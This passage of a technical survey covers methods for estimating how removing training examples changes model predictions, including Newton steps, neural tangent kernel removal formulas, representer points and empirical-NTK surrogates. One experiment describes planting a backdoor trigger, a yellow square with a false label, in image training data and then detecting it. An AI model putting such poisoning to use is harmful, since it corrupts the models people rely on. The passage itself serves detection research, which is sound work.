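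Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates to hold for larger $d$, and their experiments are consistent with this. One experiment used 65,536 simulated examples and 512 features, so $d$ was above $\sqrt n=256$. When they removed random sets of examples, the Newton step was substantially more accurate than the influence function, especially for large sets. It was also more accurate than the sum of rescaled single-example estimates, which doesn't account for the drop in total curvature when $k$ examples are removed. Multiplying the sum by $n/(n-k)$ corrected most of this error. The factor is close to 1 for $k=1$, and it would not change an LDS, because every subset has the same size and multiplying all the estimates by a constant preserves their ranks.

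### Penalties with a corner

Newton's method also needs a smooth penalty, but many models with more features than examples use a penalty that isn't smooth. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which has a corner at zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. Removing an example can switch a parameter between zero and nonzero, which no derivative at the old fit can predict. The usual workaround assumes that no parameter switches, so it keeps the zero parameters at zero and takes the Newton step in the others. This assumption is generally false, but the resulting estimates do well in experiments.

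In October 2026, a team of researchers at Google, Columbia and Carnegie Mellon explained why. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions*, study the loss on the removed example itself, the quantity that cross-validation averages. They compare full retraining with retraining in which the zero parameters must stay at zero. The expected difference in that loss is at most a constant times

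$$\frac{\log^{3/2}(en)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. For a million examples the fraction is about 0.057. In 2024, Auddy and colleagues had obtained a rate of $n^{-1/24}$ up to logarithms, which is still 0.56 at a million. In 2025, Bellec obtained a rate close to the new one for several penalties with corners, though, as Lin and colleagues point out, under narrower conditions on the loss or the noise. The proof counts the parameters that switch. With $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ growing in proportion, Lin and colleagues show that the expected number of switches is at most on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$, a vanishing share of the total.

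Their assumptions are specific:

- The features are Gaussian, possibly correlated, and $n/p$ stays between two fixed positive numbers. Leverages therefore need not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike in the Newton-step rates above.
- The penalty acts on small blocks of parameters, and the objective also includes a ridge term of fixed positive strength. The plain lasso, which has no ridge term, falls outside the theorem.
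- The loss is convex and smooth, with a bounded second derivative that changes at a bounded rate. Logistic loss qualifies and the hinge loss does not.
- The derivative of the loss at a prediction of zero has a finite third moment, which permits labels with much heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and the distribution of labels meets a further curvature condition.

The theorem covers only the error from holding the zero parameters fixed. For the Newton step that follows, Lin and colleagues rely on the analysis by Rahnama Rad and Maleki. Their main bound also concerns the loss on the removed example itself, where removal usually has the largest effect. The effect on an unrelated test example is typically much smaller, so an error of the same absolute size would matter more there.

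## Very wide two-layer networks and the neural tangent kernel

The exact removal formula for kernel ridge regression needs a model that is linear in its parameters. Neural networks are not, but a very wide one can be close to linear. Under the right training conditions, its predictions approach those of kernel ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. The removal formula can then estimate what the network would predict without one of its training examples. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, derived these estimates for a two-layer network and checked them by retraining.

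Their network has $m$ neurons, and $m$ is its width. Neuron $r$ multiplies the input by its own list of weights $w_r$ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The name for this rule, $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$, is ReLU. The second layer adds up the neurons' outputs:

$$f(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x).$$

Each $a_r$ is a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, that never changes, so training adjusts only the first-layer weights $W$. These start at $W(0)$, a set of independent Gaussian draws with a small standard deviation $\kappa$. Every input has length 1. Training minimises

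$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i;W)-y_i\big)^2+\frac\lambda2\,\|W-W(0)\|^2.$$

The penalty applies to how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Ordinary weight decay penalises their size instead.

### The kernel in closed form

Near the starting weights, the network is approximately linear in $W$:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x;W)=f(x;W(0))+\phi(x)^\top\big(W-W(0)\big),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_W f(x;W(0)).$$

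Here $W$ is a single vector of weights. The linear model's parameters are the changes in the weights, $W-W(0)$, and its features are the gradients at the start of training. Minimising the squared loss plus the penalty is then kernel ridge regression, as in the previous section, except that the network has an initial output. This output has a standard deviation of $\kappa/\sqrt2$, so it is near zero when $\kappa$ is small, as it is here.

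The kernel is the inner product of two such gradients. The gradient with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if neuron $r$ is active on $x$ (meaning $w_r^\top x>0$) and zero otherwise. The inner product for two inputs is therefore $x^\top x'$ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. As $m$ grows, this fraction approaches the probability that a random weight vector has a positive product with both inputs. If the angle between the inputs is $\vartheta$, the weight vectors that qualify fill a wedge of angle $\pi-\vartheta$ out of a full turn of $2\pi$. Since $\vartheta=\arccos(x^\top x')$, the limit is

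$$K^\infty(x,x')=\frac{x^\top x'\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x^\top x')\big)}{2\pi}.$$

The kernel is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for inputs at right angles. It does not depend on the labels or the trained weights.

### Why the features hardly change

The linear model uses the gradients at the start of training. The real network's gradients change as its weights move, so the linear model is a good approximation only if those gradients change very little.

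Width keeps them stable because each of the $m$ neurons contributes at most on the order of $1/\sqrt m$ to the gradient. The more neurons the network has, the less each has to move to produce a given change in the output. Zhang and Zhang show that, with high probability, no neuron moves farther than a distance $R$ of order $n/(\lambda\sqrt m)$. $R$ shrinks with width, but the bound on the combined movement of all the neurons does not, so the network can still fit its labels.

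For a given input $x$, a neuron's gradient changes only when the neuron switches between active and inactive. If its weight vector $w_r$ moves by at most $R$, the neuron can switch only if $w_r^\top x$ starts within $R$ of zero. This starting value is Gaussian with standard deviation $\kappa$, so the probability that it lies in that range is at most $2R/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\kappa)$. For a fixed $\kappa$, this bound falls as $1/\sqrt m$, and so does the bound on the gap between the trained network and its linear version. The starting kernel of a finite network also approaches $K^\infty$ at this rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

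### Deleting an example from the kernel

To estimate a removal, Zhang and Zhang put the matrix $K^\infty$ of NTK values between training inputs into the exact removal formula. With $G=(K^\infty+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $g_i$ for its $i$-th column, the prediction without example $i$ is

$$f_{-i}(x)=k(x)^\top\Big(G-\frac{g_i g_i^\top}{G_{ii}}\Big)y.$$

The subtraction sets row $i$ and column $i$ to zero, and the remaining entries form the correct inverse for the other $n-1$ examples. Subtracting the original prediction $k(x)^\top G y$ from the new one gives $\Delta_i(x)$, the exact leave-one-out effect for kernel ridge regression. For a network, the estimate can therefore be wrong only where the network differs from kernel ridge regression with its kernel.

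Zhang and Zhang report the effect on the test loss. If $y$ is the test label, the loss after removal minus the loss before it is

$$\tfrac12\big(f_{-i}(x)-y\big)^2-\tfrac12\big(f(x)-y\big)^2=\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\Delta_i(x)+\tfrac12\,\Delta_i(x)^2.$$

A positive value means that the example was helping.

Their theorem bounds the gap between the fully trained network and the kernel. For $0<\lambda<\sqrt n$, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting weights, if $\kappa$ is at most of order $\sqrt\delta\,\lambda\epsilon/n$ and the width is at least of order

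$$m\sim\frac{n^8}{\kappa^2\,\epsilon^2\,\delta^4\,\lambda^6}.$$

A second theorem extends the bound to the change in test loss, provided that the predictions stay bounded.

At the largest $\kappa$ allowed, the required width becomes $n^{10}/(\epsilon^4\delta^5\lambda^8)$, up to an unknown constant. Ignoring that constant, the formula gives about $10^{22}$ neurons for 5,000 training examples, even with $\lambda$ at its upper limit and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ as large as 1. Resolving an effect of 0.01 requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 or less, which multiplies the width by at least another $10^8$. The theorem shows that the estimate becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, but it gives no guarantee for any network that anyone could train.

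In this limit, the fixed-seed leave-one-out effect also equals the average over seeds. The kernel prediction does not depend on the seed, so seed noise vanishes as the width grows and $\kappa$ shrinks.

### Retraining at four widths

Zhang and Zhang tested networks with 10,000 to 80,000 neurons. One task was to tell 7s from 9s in MNIST, and the other to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each task had 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The networks trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, each using the whole training set, with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\kappa=0.01$. At the largest width, the MNIST network has about 63 million trainable weights, or more than 12,000 per training image.

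They then retrained without single examples and compared the actual changes in test loss with the kernel's estimates:

| Width | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

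The estimates were far more accurate than the theorem guarantees at these widths, and they improved with the width $m$ at about the rate expected from the proof. If the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, the gap between the Pearson correlation and 1 should shrink as $1/m$, because it depends on the square of the error. When the width increased eightfold, from the smallest to the largest, the gap shrank by a factor of about 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on MNIST.

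The choice of examples inflates these scores. Zhang and Zhang's plots at width 80,000 show the 40 most influential training examples, and the correlations presumably come from the same kind of selection. Such a selection can contain strongly helpful and strongly harmful images with nothing in between. If there were 20 of each, an estimate that got every sign right but ordered the images at random within each group would still have an average Spearman correlation of 0.75. With the same split and every sign right, the 0.858 at width 10,000 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.43 within each group, and the 0.961 at width 80,000 to about 0.84.

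The other 4,960 examples have smaller effects. A mismatch between network and kernel that hardly matters for the top 40 could be larger than the effect of a typical image, so we can't assume the scores apply to randomly chosen examples.

The experiment also follows the theory's assumptions closely. The starting weights and the steps are small, and the penalty holds the weights near their starting values, whereas ordinary weight decay would pull them towards zero. Zhang and Zhang repeated the comparison for all ten classes, with $\lambda=4$ on MNIST and $\lambda=10$ on CIFAR-10, and report that the results again agreed with the theory. They leave deep and convolutional networks to future work.

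### Why the influence function fails under weak regularisation

Basu and colleagues had found in experiments that influence functions for neural networks need regularisation to be accurate. The kernel limit provides an explanation.

If the second layer is fixed, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in its first-layer weights, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Hessian of the penalised loss is then the Gauss-Newton matrix plus $\lambda I$, and the influence function is the kernel formula without the leverage correction. Zhang and Zhang point out that the influence function uses the model's error on example $i$ after training on it, $f(x_i)-y_i$, instead of the error after training without it, $f_{-i}(x_i)-y_i$. Under weak regularisation, the error after training on the example goes to zero, while the error after training without it stays large.

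They turn this into a lower bound on the influence function's error. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions.) The leverage of each example is a weighted average of $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ over all the eigenvalues $\mu$, so it can't fall below the value for the smallest one. Apart from a correction of $\frac12\Delta_i(x)^2$, this gives

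$$\frac{|\text{error}|}{|\text{true effect}|}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\min}+\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the right-hand side goes to 1, and the influence function misses the whole effect. In the two-point example of the previous section, $\mu_{\min}=0.5$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the bound is 0.50 and the actual leverage was 0.625. At $\lambda=0.01$, the bound is 0.98 and the actual leverage was 0.987.

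Zhang and Zhang varied the regularisation strength $\lambda$ from 1/16 to 16 on both image tasks and found that the lower bound tracked the average error well in the kernel limit. The corresponding upper bound uses the largest eigenvalue, which grows in proportion to $n$, so it is almost always close to 1 and gives little information. Strong regularisation therefore removes the guaranteed minimum error, but it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular example.

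### Examples in sparse regions

The error also depends on how many similar examples there are. Suppose the training set contains $c$ copies of one input, orthogonal to all the other inputs, and the network's kernel is $K^\infty$. The leverage of each copy is then $0.5/(0.5c+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the influence function underestimates the effect of removing a copy on the output there by about 83% when there is one copy, 10% when there are 10 and 1% when there are 100. With many copies, removing one hardly changes the prediction at that input, because the network still trains on the others.

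Zhang and Zhang prove a version of this for data that fall into tight clusters. Their upper bound on the relative error is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_k}$, other things being equal, where $p_k$ is the share of the data in the example's cluster. The second is the same second-order correction as before. The theorem requires strong regularisation. Even for clusters of radius 0.001, $\lambda$ must exceed about 7% of the kernel matrix's largest eigenvalue. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the influence function's error was related to the estimated density of the data around each example for both large and small $\lambda$.

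This is a problem for anyone using influence functions to find the most influential examples, because those tend to be unusual. In the CIFAR-10 task, images of planes with little influence mostly had daylight or an airport in the background, while the influential ones had more varied backgrounds, such as grassland, dusk or midnight. Zhang and Zhang also sorted the training set into ten groups, from the most harmful to the most helpful. The groups at the two ends added the most to the complexity of the fitted function, measured by the length of its parameter vector in feature space.

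An example's influence can also change during training. With a fixed kernel and no penalty, the prediction after training for time $t$ is

$$f(x;t)=k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-2tK/n}\big)\,y,$$

where the matrix exponential makes the network learn patterns with large eigenvalues first. Zhang and Zhang flipped 40% of the training labels and used this formula to find the most influential image for each of 1,000 test images at different times. Correctly labelled images dominated early on. The mislabelled ones then took over as the network began to fit them, and later receded.

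### Deeper networks and the average error

Bachmann and colleagues applied the removal formula to deeper networks in which every layer trains. Their kernel has no single short formula, but it can be built up one layer at a time. For two inputs, let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the average product of a unit's outputs at layer $l$ over random weights, and let $\dot\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the corresponding average for the slopes of the activation function. The NTK then satisfies

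$$\Theta^{(l+1)}=\Theta^{(l)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(l+1)}+\Sigma^{(l+1)}.$$

The first term comes from the gradients of the earlier layers' weights and the second from those of the new layer.

They also extended the formula to models with no penalty. The residual $r_i$ and the factor $1-h_{ii}$ both go to zero as $\lambda$ does, but their ratio has a finite limit. If the kernel matrix is invertible, the limit is $(K^{-1}y)_i/(K^{-1})_{ii}$. The formula can therefore still estimate the effect of removing an example from a network that fits all its labels perfectly, whereas the influence function gives zero for every example.

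Bachmann and colleagues used the kernel of an infinitely wide five-layer network to compare the leave-one-out error, averaged over the training set, with the error on test images. The two errors were already close with about 500 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they matched very precisely with 20,000. They stayed close when the researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones. These results support using the leave-one-out error to estimate performance on new data. They are much weaker evidence about single examples, because an average can be right while the individual effects are wrong, and because both errors were computed with the kernel instead of a trained network.

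Another of their experiments shows that a narrower model can behave very differently. They froze the first layer of a network at random values and trained only the output layer on 5,000 MNIST images. The average leave-one-out error spiked when the width was close to 5,000, where there are just enough features to fit every label, and fell again as the width grew. Near the spike, removing an image from the training set can make the prediction for that image very wrong, even though the model trained on all the images fits it perfectly.

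### Changes in the spread of predictions

Kernels can also estimate how removing a training example changes the spread of predictions across training runs, an effect that Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed in small networks. *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) treats the outputs of networks trained with different seeds as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel for two inputs is the product of a network's outputs on them, averaged over random weights, whereas the NTK compares gradients.

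Given noisy labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the process predicts

$$\text{mean}=k(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=K(x,x)-k(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k(x).$$

The mean is a kernel ridge prediction with $\lambda=\sigma^2$, so the exact removal formula applies to it. By the same deletion step, removing example $i$ raises the variance by $a_i(x)^2/G_{ii}$, where $G=(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$ and $a_i(x)$ is the weight of label $i$ in the prediction. This increase does not depend on any label. If the model predicts an example's label perfectly without training on it, removing that example leaves the mean unchanged but can still make the predictions less certain.

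Ye and colleagues tested the change in the mean against fully connected networks trained to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10. For each of 90 randomly chosen examples, they trained 50 networks with the example and 50 without it, then compared the average predictions on that example. (These numbers come from the caption of their plot, but the main text gives 50 examples and 100 networks per dataset.) The Gaussian process estimates correlated better with retraining than did influence functions or TracIn, which adds up gradient products over the course of training. Computing the Gaussian process estimates took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, while the retraining took 100 hours.

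Random selection makes this a fairer sample than a list of top examples, and averaging over 50 networks reduces the seed noise. But Ye and colleagues rescaled all the estimates to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't check their absolute size. They also measured each effect on the removed example itself, where it is easiest to detect. They prove that, under mild conditions on the kernel, the distance between the two prediction distributions has zero slope at the removed example, as it would at a peak. In their experiments on images it was a peak, and for trained networks the peak was at or very near the removed image. The test therefore gives little evidence about effects on unrelated images.

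### Squared loss and fixed features

The exact formula requires squared loss, but most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the multi-class version of logistic loss. In the linear approximation, such a network becomes a kernel logistic regression, and the Newton step only approximates the effect of removing an example. The estimate would then have two sources of error, the changing curvature of the loss and the difference between the network and its kernel.

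A larger restriction is that the features must not change during training. Ordinary networks learn features from their data, and these can be far better than the random ones they start with. Bachmann and colleagues measured the difference by retraining only the last layer of several image networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. ResNet18 reached 67.2% test accuracy with features learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and 37.7% with its earlier layers left at random values.

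The leave-one-out accuracies were 67.5% and 37.1%, and across four networks the largest gap from test accuracy was 1.8 percentage points. The removal formula is exact here even with learned features, because the features come from ImageNet and removing a CIFAR-10 image can't change them. If a network learns its features from the same images it classifies, removing one image changes the kernel as well as the fit. No kernel fixed before training can account for that change, though one taken from the trained network at least includes the features the network learned.

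## Kernel models built from a trained network

After training a network, we can freeze its learned features and fit a kernel machine to them. If its outputs nearly match the network's, the kernel machine can serve as a surrogate. Example $i$'s contribution to a prediction is $\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$, its representer weight times its similarity to the test input $x$. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat these contributions as a measure of influence because the contributions divide the prediction among the training examples. But a contribution is not a leave-one-out effect, and researchers have often tested such surrogates without removing any training data.

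### Representer points

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer multiplies the features by a matrix $\Theta$ to get one logit per class, $z(x)=\Theta\phi(x)$. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used this structure to write the logits as a kernel sum. They add a penalty $\lambda\|\Theta\|^2$ to the average training loss and train until the gradient with respect to $\Theta$ is zero:

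$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}\,\phi(x_i)^\top+2\lambda\Theta=0.$$

Solving for $\Theta$ and multiplying by $\phi(x)$ gives

$$z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ has one entry per class. With cross-entropy loss, the entry for class $c$ is $(y_{ic}-p_{ic})/(2\lambda n)$, where $p_{ic}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$ for example $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The representer weight is therefore a scaled residual, as in kernel ridge regression. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory.

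The derivation requires the penalty and a zero gradient in the last layer, but the network need not have reached the lowest point of its loss. The original training may not have included one, so for an existing network, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty, using the network's own output probabilities as targets instead of the labels. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a closer copy of the network but takes longer to fit.

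One test of this method used VGG-16, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images and $\lambda=0.001$. The procedure took less than a minute. The Pearson correlation between the kernel sum's probabilities and the network's was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the two models predicted the same classes.

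In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) object that the refitted model differs from the original. They add that it is unclear how to use representer points to explain the loss on a test example rather than its logits.

### Why a contribution is not a removal effect

In the two-point example from the section on kernel ridge regression, with $\lambda=0.5$, the representer weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the test input's similarities to the two examples are 0.8 and 0.6. Example 1 contributes $0.75\times0.8=0.6$ and example 2 contributes −0.15, for a prediction of 0.45. Deleting example 1 and keeping the other weight would lower the prediction by 0.6. Retraining without example 1 lowers it by only 0.45, because the weight of example 2 changes from −0.25 to 0. Example 2 has a label of 0, so its weight was negative only to offset the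 contribution of example 1.

The same adjustment happens in any kernel ridge regression. Write $K_{-i}$ and $k_{-i}$ for the kernel matrix and the list of kernel values without example $i$. Adding up the changes in all the weights gives

$$\Delta_i(x)=-\alpha_i\Big[K(x_i,x)-k_{-i}(x)^\top(K_{-i}+\lambda I)^{-1}k_{-i}(x_i)\Big].$$

The subtracted term is the value that a ridge regression on the other examples would predict for the similarity $K(x_i,x)$. The removal effect therefore includes only the part of the similarity that this regression doesn't predict, whereas a contribution includes all of it.

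When the data contain near-duplicates, an example's contribution to a prediction can differ greatly from the effect of removing it and refitting. Suppose ten identical training examples have label 1, a kernel value of 1 with each other and a kernel value of 0 with everything else. With $\lambda=0.1$, each contributes 0.099 to the prediction at that input, but removing one and refitting lowers the prediction by only 0.0011.

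An example's contribution to a prediction can even have the opposite sign from its effect on that prediction. If a test input has similarities of 0.2 and 0.9 to the same two training examples, example 1 contributes +0.15 to a prediction of −0.075. Refitting the model without example 1 raises the prediction to 0, because the negative weight on example 2 disappears too.

### What representer points have been used for

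Yeh and colleagues tested whether representer weights could help find mislabelled images. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of CIFAR-10 images of cars and horses and trained a logistic regression on it, which reached a test accuracy of only 55%. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of the size of each image's weight for its own label, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. Checking by representer weight found as many wrong labels as checking by influence function and led to higher test accuracy, and both did better than checking in random order.

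This experiment involves retraining on corrected labels, without removing any images. It also doesn't test the kernel, because with cross-entropy an example's weight for its own label is proportional to $1-p_i$, which ranks the images in the same order as their training loss. Yeh and colleagues fitted the model to the labels for this test. If they had fitted it to another network's outputs, the weights would have measured the disagreement between the two models.

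In another experiment, on photographs of animals, the network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for all 12. Each showed an antelope with another animal, and the label named the other animal. Yeh and colleagues suggested removing such images from the dataset or allowing several labels per image, but did not report how either change affected the 12 errors.

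The main practical advantage of representer points is speed. On CIFAR-10, scoring all the training images for one test image took 0.10 seconds on average, after a single refit of about 7 seconds. The influence function took 267 seconds per test image. For more than 300 of 1,000 test images, it also gave every training image a score of exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues attribute these zeros to measuring the effect on the test loss, which is nearly flat when the network is confident. Representer points avoid the problem by using the logits.

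*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) tested how well representer points and its own method, based on randomised experiments, identify the data sources behind a prediction. Representer points did better on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, but worse on ImageNet, and they failed on both CIFAR-10 datasets. The choice of $\lambda$ could be crucial, because a small value tended to give the weights too much importance and the similarities too little.

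*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) reports removal tests on models with very many features. Each method's score is the change in the prediction after deleting the examples it ranks as most helpful, so a more negative score is better. On a set of newsgroup posts, ordinary representer points scored −2.47 and the influence function −2.58, while random deletion scored about 0. A version of representer points adapted to these models scored −3.73 and ran more than 25 times faster than the influence function.

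### Other kernels and other weights

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, extend the idea to any score of the form $\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$. They prove that a score must have this form if it satisfies five conditions. Two of these are that the score changes continuously with the test input, and that a training example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other prediction.

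The exact leave-one-out effect for kernel ridge regression also has this form, with weight $-r_i/(1-h_{ii})$ and kernel $\phi(x_i)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)$. But it generally fails a further condition that Tsai and colleagues call efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction. In the two-point example, the leave-one-out effects are −0.45 and +0.083. With their signs reversed, they add up to 0.367, not the prediction of 0.45. Scores that satisfy efficiency therefore generally can't equal the leave-one-out effects.

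Tsai and colleagues compare several kernels, including the last-layer kernel and the empirical NTK, which is the inner product of an actual network's parameter gradients at two inputs. They also compare three ways of choosing the weights:

- fit a kernel machine to the network's outputs, as Yeh and colleagues do for an existing network;
- skip the fit and use the derivative of the network's own training loss at each example;
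- add up these derivatives over the course of training, multiplied by the learning rate, each time the network trains on the example.

They tested the scores by removal on four two-class tasks, each with about 12,000 training examples. The networks were small convolutional ones, with about 95,000 parameters for images and 1.6 million for text. For each test example, Tsai and colleagues removed the 2% to 10% of training examples that a method ranked as most harmful, and measured how much the prediction score rose. They averaged over removals of different sizes and over many networks with different starting values:

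| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence function | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Empirical NTK, weights added up during training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

On the text tasks, the influence function used only the last layer, which probably explains its low scores there. Representer points also use only the last layer, and on one text task they did little better than random removal. The empirical NTK includes gradients from every layer.

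The choice of weights also affected how well the models predicted the effect of removing examples. With the empirical NTK as the kernel, weights fitted to copy the network's outputs did worst, scoring 1.88 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10. The loss derivatives scored 2.41 and 2.81, and summing them over training raised the scores to 3.52 and 3.26. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens once the network has converged, so its final gradients contain less information about the examples.

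These results are for groups of up to about 1,200 examples. A method can score well by picking a generally harmful group, even if its estimates for the individual examples are inaccurate.

### Surrogates with the empirical NTK

The full empirical NTK takes a lot of computation because a network with $C$ classes has $C$ gradients for every input, so $n$ inputs give a matrix with $nC$ rows and columns. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, reduce this to $n$ rows and columns with what they call the trace NTK. For two inputs, it takes the inner product of their gradients for each class, sums these and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so identical inputs always have a similarity of 1.

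They also use random projection to reduce each gradient to 10,240 numbers, adapting software from TRAK, an attribution method that also uses projected gradients. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the projection cut the time to compute the kernel from 389 hours to just over one hour.

Engel and colleagues then fit a linear classifier on the kernel values, using the original training labels. Its logit for each class is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, and they divide the constant equally among the training examples. To check this surrogate against the network, they rank test inputs by the probability each model gives to the correct class, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs that both models order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways.

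Across eight combinations of network and dataset, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. For ResNet18 it was 0.776, so the surrogate and the network ordered about 89% of input pairs the same way, ignoring ties. $\tau$ is a stricter test than the Pearson correlation for representer points, because it depends on the order of inputs even when all the probabilities are close to 1. The surrogate's test accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of ResNet18's.

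In a further experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave these images a false label. A network trained on the modified set assigned that label to any test image with a square. They then used each kernel to find the five training images most similar to each test image, and flagged the test image as poisoned if three of the five had the square. The table below compares the kernels. Precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that were flagged.

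| Kernel | $\tau$, ResNet18 | $\tau$, images with a square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.569 | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Trace NTK, projected | 0.737 | 0.418 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Trace NTK without division by length | 0.658 | 0.125 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Last-layer features | 0.630 | 0.454 | 1.65% | 50.61% |

On the images with a square, the last-layer kernel had a higher $\tau$ than the trace NTK without division by length, but it was useless for tracing the images to their source. Its surrogate was also 81 percentage points less accurate than the network on these images, while the surrogate using the trace NTK without division by length was within 0.2 points of the network. A higher $\tau$ alone therefore doesn't show that a kernel is better at finding the responsible training data. The tracing test used only the similarities, not the fitted weights, and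 Engel and colleagues did not retrain the network without the poisoned images.

No small group of training images dominated a prediction. The contributions were spread across whole classes, so a list of the top few images could be misleading. The spread comes partly from dividing by the gradient lengths, which evens out the contributions.

### Dual influence functions

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *Extending Kernel Trick to Influence Functions*, also use the empirical NTK, but they calculate how all the network's parameters change when training examples are removed. They replace the network by its linear approximation around reference parameters $\theta'$ and penalise the distance from $\theta'$. The trained parameters are then $\theta'$ plus a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. This holds for any subset of the data, so a removal can be described by the change in one coefficient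 per training example and output, however many parameters the network has.

The removed examples' weights must become zero. To find the changes $\delta_r$ in the remaining weights, Sun and Valaee solve a linear system. For a model with a single output, it simplifies to

$$(B K_{rr}+\lambda n_r I)\,\delta_r=B K_{rf}\,\alpha_f+\lambda n_f\,\alpha_r,$$

where $r$ marks the $n_r$ remaining examples, $f$ marks the $n_f$ removed ones, and $B$ is a diagonal matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the remaining examples. The first term on the right replaces what the removed examples had supplied to the fit. The second appears because the loss is an average, so each remaining example counts for slightly more.

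Sun and Valaee call the result an influence function, but they compute it using only the curvature of the remaining data. In this report's terms, it is a Newton-step estimate, so it is exact for the linearised model when the loss is squared error.

The system has one row for each output of each remaining example. This saves a lot of computation when the network is large and the dataset is small, but the method must also store the kernel matrix. For 55,000 images and ten classes, that matrix would generally have about 300 billion entries. The system shrinks as more examples are removed, so removing just one takes the most computation.

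Their experiments removed large groups:

| Model | Training data | Loss | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised network, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 2,000 MNIST images, ten classes | Cross-entropy | 10% to 90%, from all classes |
| Linearised convolutional network, three blocks of 128 channels | 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared error | 10% to 90%, from one class |
| Infinitely wide network, three hidden layers | 10,000 MNIST images, ten classes | Cross-entropy | 50% of each class |
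| Infinitely wide convolutional network, three layers | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared error | 50% of each class |

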